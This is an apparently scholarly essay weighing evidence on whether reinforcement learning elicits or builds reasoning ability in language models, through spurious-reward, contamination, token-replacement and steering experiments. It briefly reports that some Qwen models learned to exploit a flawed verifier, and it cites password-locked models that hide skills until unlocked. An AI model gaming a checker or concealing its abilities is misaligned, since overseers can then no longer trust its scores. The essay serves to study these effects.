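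The problem concerns wind pressure on a sail, which varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind's speed. The solution comes down to the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7. The untrained model usually got every step right up to the cube root, and it gave 12.7 in 58% of 128 samples, so the problem taught it little even about wind pressure. Yet training on this problem raised its accuracy on number theory problems from 24.2% to 79.0%, and on geometry problems from 39.0% to 56.1%, which is more mathematics than it could have learned from one numerical answer.

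Nearly all of the model's attempts at the wind problem succeeded by step 100, but its average over the six tests rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540, so practising the problem was evidently useful for something other than learning to solve it. By step 1,860 the model was answering the problem with a correct calculation surrounded by multilingual gibberish, but it still scored 74% on MATH-500 with readable solutions.

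Wang and colleagues also changed the answer key. The answer in the original data was 12.8, which is slightly off.

| Training on the wind problem | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Answer key says 12.8 | 74.8% |
| Answer key says 12.7 (correct) | 73.4% |
| Answer key gives a large number the model never reaches | 64.4% |
| Answer key says 4, which the model sometimes gives | 57.0% |
| No reward, only a bonus for varied output | 63.4% |

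These are the best scores from each run, so they slightly overstate how well all the trained versions did. All the runs with an answer key also included the bonus for varied output. If the model never reaches the listed answer, every attempt fails and only the bonus has any effect, which explains why that run scored about the same as the one with no reward. About 27 of the 37 points gained with the correct key therefore required no information about any answer. Information in the reward still mattered, since the correct key added roughly the other ten points, and rewarding a wrong answer that the model could learn to give led to a lower score than no reward.

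The bonus for varied output also makes clipping a less complete explanation. Clipping favours tokens that are already likely, while the bonus spreads probability more widely, yet both raised the scores of Qwen2.5-Math models. One possible reason is that the untrained models had a bad way of answering, and almost any change to them was enough to end it. On one MATH-500 problem, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model repeated the question, then wrote "Highlight" over and over without giving an answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the gain comes from correcting such format faults, both when training on some of the single problems and when training on the full set, but they report that the wind problem produced a further improvement.

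Models without such faults should gain less, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did. Training on the wind problem raised its MATH-500 score from 40.8% to 45.8%, while training on all 1,209 problems raised it to only 43.2%. A model distilled from R1 gained an average of 6.9 points from the single problem and 10.5 from a set of 16.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the method to other subjects. Training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and an artificial problem that combined several subjects worked better than natural ones. A model cannot learn chemistry from a single mathematics problem, so it must already have had the knowledge. The result does not show that every gain from self-training comes from existing ability, because the study looked for problems that bring out as much of that ability as possible.

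### Remembered test problems

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have done well under random rewards because it had already seen the test problems. Wu and colleagues gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let it continue. It reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. The related model Qwen2.5-7B, when given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", filled in the missing condition that 2²⁴ must be a perfect nth power and correctly answered 7.

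The same test gives very different results for newer problems:

| Test | Exact completions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 60% of the problem |
|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% |
| AMC | 42.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% |

This is strong evidence that Qwen's pretraining data included many of the older problems. It also fits Shao and colleagues' finding that random rewards produced large gains on AIME 2024 but small ones on AIME 2025.

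To test rewards on problems that no model could have seen, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions at random, using whole numbers from 0 to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and kept 300 for validation, in separate runs for expressions with five and ten steps. Because the answers often have many decimal places, a reward for exact matches would almost never pay out. They used partial credit instead:

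r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. A tiny constant added to |b| prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 100.4 earns about 0.80 and an answer of 110 earns 0.45.

The model improved steadily with the correct reward. Random and wrong-answer rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, which faded on the ten-step problems, and reversing the correct reward quickly ruined performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards work on MATH-500 because they help the model retrieve memorised answers, not because the model is strong at mathematics.

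The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The arithmetic problems are new to the model, but they also differ from MATH-500 because they require long, exact calculation rather than a choice of method. A habit that helps on competition problems might therefore not help with them. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar problems changed, which memorised answers could not explain. But the model stopped using code when they reworded those problems as different stories. It may have memorised ways of solving particular types of problem, which would be something between remembering answers and reasoning.

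*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorisation inside the network and describes layers through which training on bad rewards seems to switch a model from reasoning to recall. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question the model had newly learned to solve would also meet that definition, so it is hard to tell from this evidence whether the model remembered the answer or got better at solving the problem.

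Contamination both supports and weakens the elicitation argument. If the base model had memorised an answer, pretraining certainly supplied it, but the gain is then not evidence of where reasoning comes from. An experiment on contaminated problems can show that training made stored answers easier to reach, but not whether self-training on new problems builds new skills.

The arithmetic experiment gives some evidence that training can build new abilities. With the correct reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score rose above the best score that the untrained model achieved in 16 attempts per problem. But 16 attempts is a small number, and the model could already do single calculations well, so the gain may again come from performing each step more reliably. Still, the improvement required an informative reward. The partial credit depended on how close each answer was, so it gave the model somewhat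 more information than a right-or-wrong reward would and much more than a random one would.

### Starting scores that were too low

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that some of these gains are partly due to poor measurement. They examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and the one-problem study, and compared the papers' starting scores with those in Qwen's official releases and in standardised evaluations. In most of the papers, the starting scores were so much lower that the size of the improvement was unclear. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly evaluated.

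They list ordinary causes, such as the wrong prompt format, a poorly chosen sampling temperature, a length limit that cuts answers short, and software that fails to find the answer in the text. Fixing these requires no training. If reinforcement learning only teaches a model to cope with a badly designed test, it has not improved the model's reasoning.

Prompts have an especially large effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Liu, Chen and colleagues found in their study of R1-Zero-like training that Qwen's official chat format greatly lowered the model's score, and Wu and colleagues later found the same. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score the model got without that format when it chose the most likely token at each step. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later post by the *Spurious Rewards* team, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the model's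 MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Meaningless filler text also improved the score substantially in the team's earlier experiments. Such prompts contain no mathematics, yet one gave nearly as large a gain as 300 steps of training on random rewards.

Lowering the sampling temperature can have a similar effect. The same model scored 70.8% on MATH-500 after training with random rewards, and Karan and Du got 69.0% from it without training by sampling at a low temperature. Both changes may have worked by making the model's output less erratic, but the comparison is only suggestive because the studies may have used different prompts and settings.

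These objections make the result less surprising, but they strengthen the case for elicitation in this model. If an irrelevant prompt brings out most of the improvement, the ability was present in a practical sense before training. The objections also cast doubt on the gain from correct answers, because it was measured from the same low score. The version of *Spurious Rewards* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning recommends testing new methods on several model families and including random rewards as a control. A gain much larger than the control's would be better evidence that the information in the reward mattered.

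*Checking the Checkers* treats the cause of the random-reward gains as unsettled because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. The explanations are also compatible. Clipping could favour the model's most likely output, which might be a memorised answer on one problem and a Python program on another, and a poor prompt could have hidden both.

### The same attempts for two models

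Qwen and Llama could also differ in their results for two reasons. They write different attempts during training, so they get rewards for different things, and they may also respond differently to the same reward. One proposed explanation for the random-reward gains depends only on the attempts. Under this explanation, a stronger model writes more correct solutions, so random rewards and penalties do less harm on balance.

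*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) separates the two by using stored attempts. In each comparison, two OLMo 2 checkpoints, P1 and P2, trained on the same attempts with the same random rewards. They started with the same values for the small set of added parameters that training adjusted. P2 gained more on average than P1, and its results varied more. Both had the same number of correct attempts rewarded by chance, so the difference must come from what each checkpoint had learned earlier.

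P2 responded differently to random-reward training when the entire prompt consisted of random tokens, so the result depends on the prompt as well as P2's parameters.

This is a cleaner experiment than a comparison of two model families, but it is further from self-training because at least one of the two checkpoints must have trained on attempts it had not written, which breaks premise 1. The experiment also shows that earlier training made a difference, but not which texts were responsible.

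### Habits that a model brings to training

Researchers can test which earlier learning matters by adding one element to a model's training before running the same reinforcement learning. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) did this with four reasoning habits. The earlier Countdown puzzle, making 99 from 95, 14 and 18, can illustrate them.

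| Habit | What it would look like |
|---|---|
| Verification | Checking that 95 + 18 − 14 really makes 99 |
| Backtracking | Trying 95 + 14 = 109, seeing that 18 doesn't lead from there to 99, and starting again |
| Subgoal setting | Deciding to make 4 from 14 and 18 first |
| Backward chaining | Starting from 99 and noticing that it is 4 more than 95 |

How much a model improved through reinforcement learning depended heavily on how much it used these habits at the start. Gandhi and colleagues then primed models that lacked the habits by fine-tuning them on a small amount of text that displayed the habits. With reinforcement learning, the primed models also improved substantially. Because the researchers had added the habits themselves, they could conclude that the habits help cause self-improvement.

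This is probably because the verifier can only select among solutions the model writes. It can reward a solution in which the model caught its own mistake only if the model sometimes checks its work. DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote some self-reflection before R1-Zero's training began, whereas GPT-2, which failed to bootstrap with STaR, may have had too little useful behaviour to select. Both cases are consistent with Premise 2. The verifier did not create the useful habits, and its rewards were much less useful without them.

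Priming makes it harder to say where the final ability came from. People or another model must supply the examples, so premise 1 no longer covers the whole process, even if the model writes every solution during reinforcement learning. A small amount of fine-tuning can either teach a new habit or bring out one that the model rarely uses. The password-locked models recovered hidden skills after a single demonstration, so a model that responds quickly to priming may already have learned the habit in pretraining.

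The useful habits may also depend on the task. Gandhi and colleagues note that programming, games and creative writing could require different habits, such as making analogies or recognising what one already knows. Priming also does not always make models behave alike. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to exploit a flawed verifier even after priming, while Qwen models of similar size did.

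Experiments like these can establish causes that comparisons of released models cannot. Qwen and Llama differ in the content and amount of their pretraining text, their architecture and often their later training, so any of these could explain why one improves more. Researchers rule out most of these alternatives when they change only the priming examples or give two checkpoints identical attempts. The priming experiments show that changing a model's starting behaviour can change how much it gains, whereas Bansal and colleagues found only a correlation across checkpoints.

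Neither design can show whether an unprimed model lacked a habit or only used it rarely. To find out, researchers need to know and control everything the model read in pretraining. Abdulsalam and colleagues had this control over their small symbol-rewriting model, and its new strategies depended on suitable pretraining. They also depended on a reward that favoured valid combinations of rewrites over invalid ones, which a random reward could not do.

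## Where the trained model's choices differ from the base model's

Test scores don't show which parts of a solution training has changed, but researchers can find out by letting the base model write a solution and using the trained model's choice at selected tokens. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO, without first fine-tuning it on example solutions. They used the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 and drew 16 samples per problem, each of at most 8,192 tokens. Pass@1 was 10.00% for the base model and 19.32% for the trained model.

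### Sharpening on harder problems

They first used power sampling to see how much of the gain could come from sharpening alone.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Most likely token every time | Power sampling | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.6% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 22.9% |

Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling recovered 18% of the gain on MATH-500, far below the 87% that Karan and Du's scores imply for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Part of the difference arises because Zhang and colleagues' baseline was sampling at temperature 0.6, which already avoids many unlikely tokens. Karan and Du's method recovered about 61% when measured against a low-temperature sampling baseline, still far more than 18%.

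On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent benefit, and with the larger Qwen3-8B-Base it scored below ordinary sampling in both years. However, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Talwar and colleagues had found that this kind of sampler can get stuck. The AIME result may therefore reflect a poor search for likely solutions and does not prove that the base model rates correct solutions as unlikely.

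### Borrowing the trained model's tokens

The main experiment combined the two models within each response:

1. Both models read the problem and the text so far, and each ranks the possible next tokens.
2. If both have the same most likely token, the base model draws the next token at temperature 0.6, as it would on its own.
3. If their most likely tokens differ, the trained model's choice goes into the text.
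4. Both models read the extended text, and the process repeats.

The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, or roughly 250 per response. Together, the base and trained models solved 18.44% of the problems on one attempt, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. The 95% confidence interval for that share is wide, from 77.0% to 108.6%, because there were only 120 problems. On MATH-500, the same rule recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including one Llama pair.

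The borrowed tokens also affected the text around them. Combined responses averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248.

The high recovery is less surprising than it looks. If the base model had also written its most likely token wherever the two models agreed, the result would have been exactly what the trained model writes when it always picks its most likely token. The experiment therefore shows that the models' most likely tokens rarely differ, and that the base model's random variation elsewhere does little harm.

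Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, ran the version without random variation and matched the trained models' accuracy exactly by replacing 1% to 4% of the tokens. That rule guarantees an exact match, so their control is more informative. When they instead used a random alternative from the base model's 20 most likely tokens at the same positions, accuracy was no better than the base model's, so the trained model's particular choices matter.

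### "Alright" and "Wait"

Every combined AIME response began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Zhang and colleagues tested how much effect this word has on its own, and whether simple rules could replace the later tokens.

| Help given to the base model | One attempt | At least one success in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% | 35.0% |
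| "Alright, I" as the first words | 11.6% | 35.0% |
| "Alright", then its own most likely token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| The trained model's token wherever the models disagree | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| "Wait" in place of a section header after a formula | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Trained model, for comparison | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Forcing the base model to begin its answer with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain from training. The word contains no mathematics, so this part of the gain looks like elicitation of an existing ability. The 35% figure is rough, because "Alright, I", which copies more of the trained model's opening, recovered only 17%, and the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run.

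Tokens borrowed from the trained model after the opening added another 5.2 points, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 7.6. Using the base model's own most likely token at the same positions added only 1.5 points. Most of the later benefit therefore came from the trained model's choices rather than from making the text less random.

The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response and the base model 0.3 times, but adding the word more often was clearly not enough to improve the base model's accuracy. The fixed rules that Zhang and colleagues tried for inserting it all lowered accuracy. One rule forced "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens. Under that rule, accuracy fell to 6.25%, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. These rules were crude, and a better one might still work.

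On one AIME 2025 problem, a "Wait" from the trained model led to the correction of a counting error. The problem asks for the number of pairs of whole numbers x and y from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) = 0, which gives one family of 67 pairs and another of 51. In a response combining tokens from both models, these had just been added to get 118. The base model's most likely next token would have opened a new section, but the trained model's was "Wait". The models then checked whether the two families overlap, found that both contain (0, 0), and corrected the total to 117. The base model wrote most of this check. On its own, it had failed all 16 attempts at the problem, while the combination succeeded in 10.

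A borrowed "Wait" does not always lead the model to correct its solution. In a response about a rhombus, it introduced a correct doubt about where the diagonals lie, but the solution kept the false assumption and got the answer wrong.

### Two readings of the same 4%

The base model writes 96% of the text, including the algebra and most of the check for overlap. Defenders of the elicitation argument can argue that it must already have had the skills for that work, and that training only made it start the right step at the right time.

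On the opposite reading, the remaining 4% contains the decisions that make someone good at mathematics. Much of any solution is predictable once its direction is clear, because grammar, notation and routine calculation leave little choice. A student who could finish every proof after a teacher supplied the key steps could not yet prove theorems alone.

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, provide a useful check on the first reading, because the helper in their main experiment was a different and much larger model. A base model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote the text, and a reasoning model with 8 billion took over for single tokens where the two models' probabilities differed most. These are average scores on six mathematics tests:

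| Model | Tokens from the 8B model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B base model | None | 13.0% |
| 0.6B base model | About 4% | 29.1% |
| 0.6B base model | About 13% | 52.4% |
| 0.6B reasoning model | None | 43.4% |
| 8B reasoning model | All | 78.1% |

When a much stronger model chose 13% of its tokens, the small base model outscored the reasoning model of its own size. On AIME 2025, it went from solving none of the problems in eight attempts each to solving 56.7% of them at least once. It would be odd to say that the small model already had this ability, since the stronger model made the hardest choices. A few tokens can therefore transfer an ability from one model to another, so a high recovery rate alone does not show that the base model had it.

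The comparison also gives some support to the view that training reveals old abilities. About 4% of the tokens recovered a quarter of the gap to the 8-billion-parameter model, while a similar share recovered nine-tenths of the gap between Qwen3-4B-Base and its trained version. Closing the gap between a base model and its trained version apparently takes much less help than closing the gap to a larger model. The two studies used different tests and different rules for choosing positions, so this is only suggestive.

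### Evidence that could separate the readings

Whether training built a new ability or elicited an old one depends largely on how many of the 250 borrowed tokens matter and how unlikely the base model was to write them. If the base model gave each one a probability of 0.3 and a solution needed all 250, it would write them all about once in 10¹³¹ attempts. If only five mattered, it would write those five about once in 412 attempts, as in the earlier five-step problem. Judged by whether the base model could find the solution in a practical number of samples, the first case would be acquisition and the second would be close to elicitation.

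Many of the replacements look unimportant. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful combined responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, and found that about three-quarters of the replacements changed ordinary words, often as paraphrases. To find the replacements that matter, researchers could restore the base model's choice at one position at a time, sample many continuations and see where the success rate drops. Adding up the bits of selection for those positions would measure how far the base model was from the solution.

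*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained with RLVR. The base and trained models' probabilities were almost the same at more than 83% of token positions for the first version and more than 98% for the second. Where they differed, training mostly moved probability among tokens that were already candidates, which suggests that changing a single choice takes few bits of information. But in the first version, training also overturned some choices about which the base model had been confident. Inserting a small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's text lowered accuracy to the base model's level, which would be expected whether training reveals old abilities or builds new ones.

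In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues tested the base model by drawing at least 256 samples per problem. They also tested a mixture of the base and trained models, in which each whole response came from one model chosen at random, with the trained model used 92% of the time.

| | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
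| Mixture of whole responses | 19.0% | 38.8% | 61.5% |
| Token replacement | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The base model caught up with the trained model when given 256 attempts. This supports the view that training reveals old abilities, although some of the base model's successes may be lucky guesses.

Token replacement solved more problems than either model. It led the trained model by 6.1 points (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0) and the base model by 5.9 points (95% interval −0.3 to 10.7), though the lead over the base model could be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that the trained model's preferred choices need not reduce coverage if the base model's variety remains everywhere else. Each method had the same number of attempts, but token replacement has to run both models for every token.

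The cleanest test would use models with a known history. The password-locked models had a hidden ability, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rarely solved the longer string problems before practising on pairs. If token replacement needed about 4% of the tokens in both cases, that share could not distinguish eliciting an old ability from acquiring a new one.

### Steering the base model

The trained model can also indicate what kind of step should come next without supplying the words. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, did this with steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a network's internal activity to push it towards some behaviour. They call the trained reasoning models "thinking models", and their method works as follows:

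1. Record the thinking model's internal activity for each sentence of its solutions, and train a small network called a sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 categories.
2. Run the thinking model's solutions through the base model and find the tokens on which the two disagree. For each category, train a vector that makes the base model more likely to write the thinking model's token.
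3. Let the base model solve new problems. Wherever the two models disagree about the next token, use the thinking model's activity to identify the category, and add that category's vector to the base model's activity.

They applied this to nine pairs of base and thinking models and measured how much of the performance gap within each pair it closed on GSM8K and two sets of MATH problems.

| Thinking models | How they were trained | Gap closed | Tokens steered |
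|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (four models) | Reinforcement learning from a base model | 76% | 5% to 12% |
| R1-Distill (four models) | Distillation from R1 | 11% | 12% to 24% |
| QwQ-32B | Fine-tuning on reasoning examples, then reinforcement learning | 20% | 22% to 29% |

The 11% for distilled models matches the average over GSM8K and MATH-500, but including the third test lowers the average to about 8%. Only the Open-Reasoner-Zero models came from self-training. The fairest comparison is between two thinking models trained from Qwen2.5-32B, both of which scored above 95% on MATH-500. Steering raised the base model's score on that test from 61% to 82% with the Open-Reasoner-Zero model as the guide, but only to 66% with the distilled model.

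Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation also teaches new ones. For the 1.5-billion-parameter base models, the vectors contain at most about 23,000 numbers, far too few to hold solutions to the test problems. Vectors pointing in random directions made accuracy worse, and choosing the category at random cut the share of the gap closed from about 77% to 20–28%. These results are good evidence that the base models could perform the steps.

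The evidence is weaker on harder problems. For the two largest Open-Reasoner-Zero models, steering closed 88% to 94% of the gap on GSM8K but only 49% to 60% on the MATH problems. The thinking model also ran alongside the base model and decided which kind of step to take, so the experiment does not show that the base model could make those decisions on its own. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the figure for distilled models could be low because of how they trained the vectors.

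Zhang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about what the base model lacks. They found that the base model's uncertainty predicts very well where training changes its probabilities most, and that the hard part is choosing the right token at those points. The two results are compatible if training mainly teaches a model which familiar step to take when several are possible. The earlier disagreement about whether that counts as a new ability still applies.

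### How many parameters change

Comparing the models' parameters seems to offer more direct evidence. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the parameters had not changed. In R1-Zero, 86% were the same as in DeepSeek-V3-Base. Ordinary fine-tuning on written examples left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

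The 14% of R1-Zero's parameters that changed still amount to about 94 billion numbers, whereas half a kilobyte was enough to bring out most of Olmo3's ability on GSM8K. In the four models that Mukherjee and colleagues checked, the updates also had more than 99% of the highest possible rank, so they could not be reduced to adjustments in a few directions.

Some parameters also look unchanged only because of rounding. Developers usually store models in bfloat16, a number format with two to three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart. According to *AuroraRL* (2026), most changes to Qwen3-8B's parameters in a single update were between 0.0000001 and 0.000001, and only 1.27% of the parameters that changed still differed after rounding. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), training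 software usually keeps a more precise copy, in which small changes add up until they are large enough to remain after rounding.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with a measure designed for bfloat16 and found that 36% to 92% of parameters were unchanged after reinforcement learning. The two lowest figures, 36% and 38%, came from the long ProRL runs. When they raised the learning rate, which made each update larger, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Even so, separate runs from the same starting model tended to change the same parameters. Pretraining therefore influences where the changes occur, but this doesn't show whether the model already had the ability.

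Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to the training text, because a model needs little adjustment to make its own typical output more likely. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning left 91.2% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's parameters unchanged, even though it uses the same objective as ordinary fine-tuning. Preference training, which they classify as a form of reinforcement learning, left only about 7% unchanged when the text was unlike the model's own. We would therefore expect few parameters to change whenever a model learns from its own solutions. Such training can still extend a skill, as it did in the 100-digit addition experiment.
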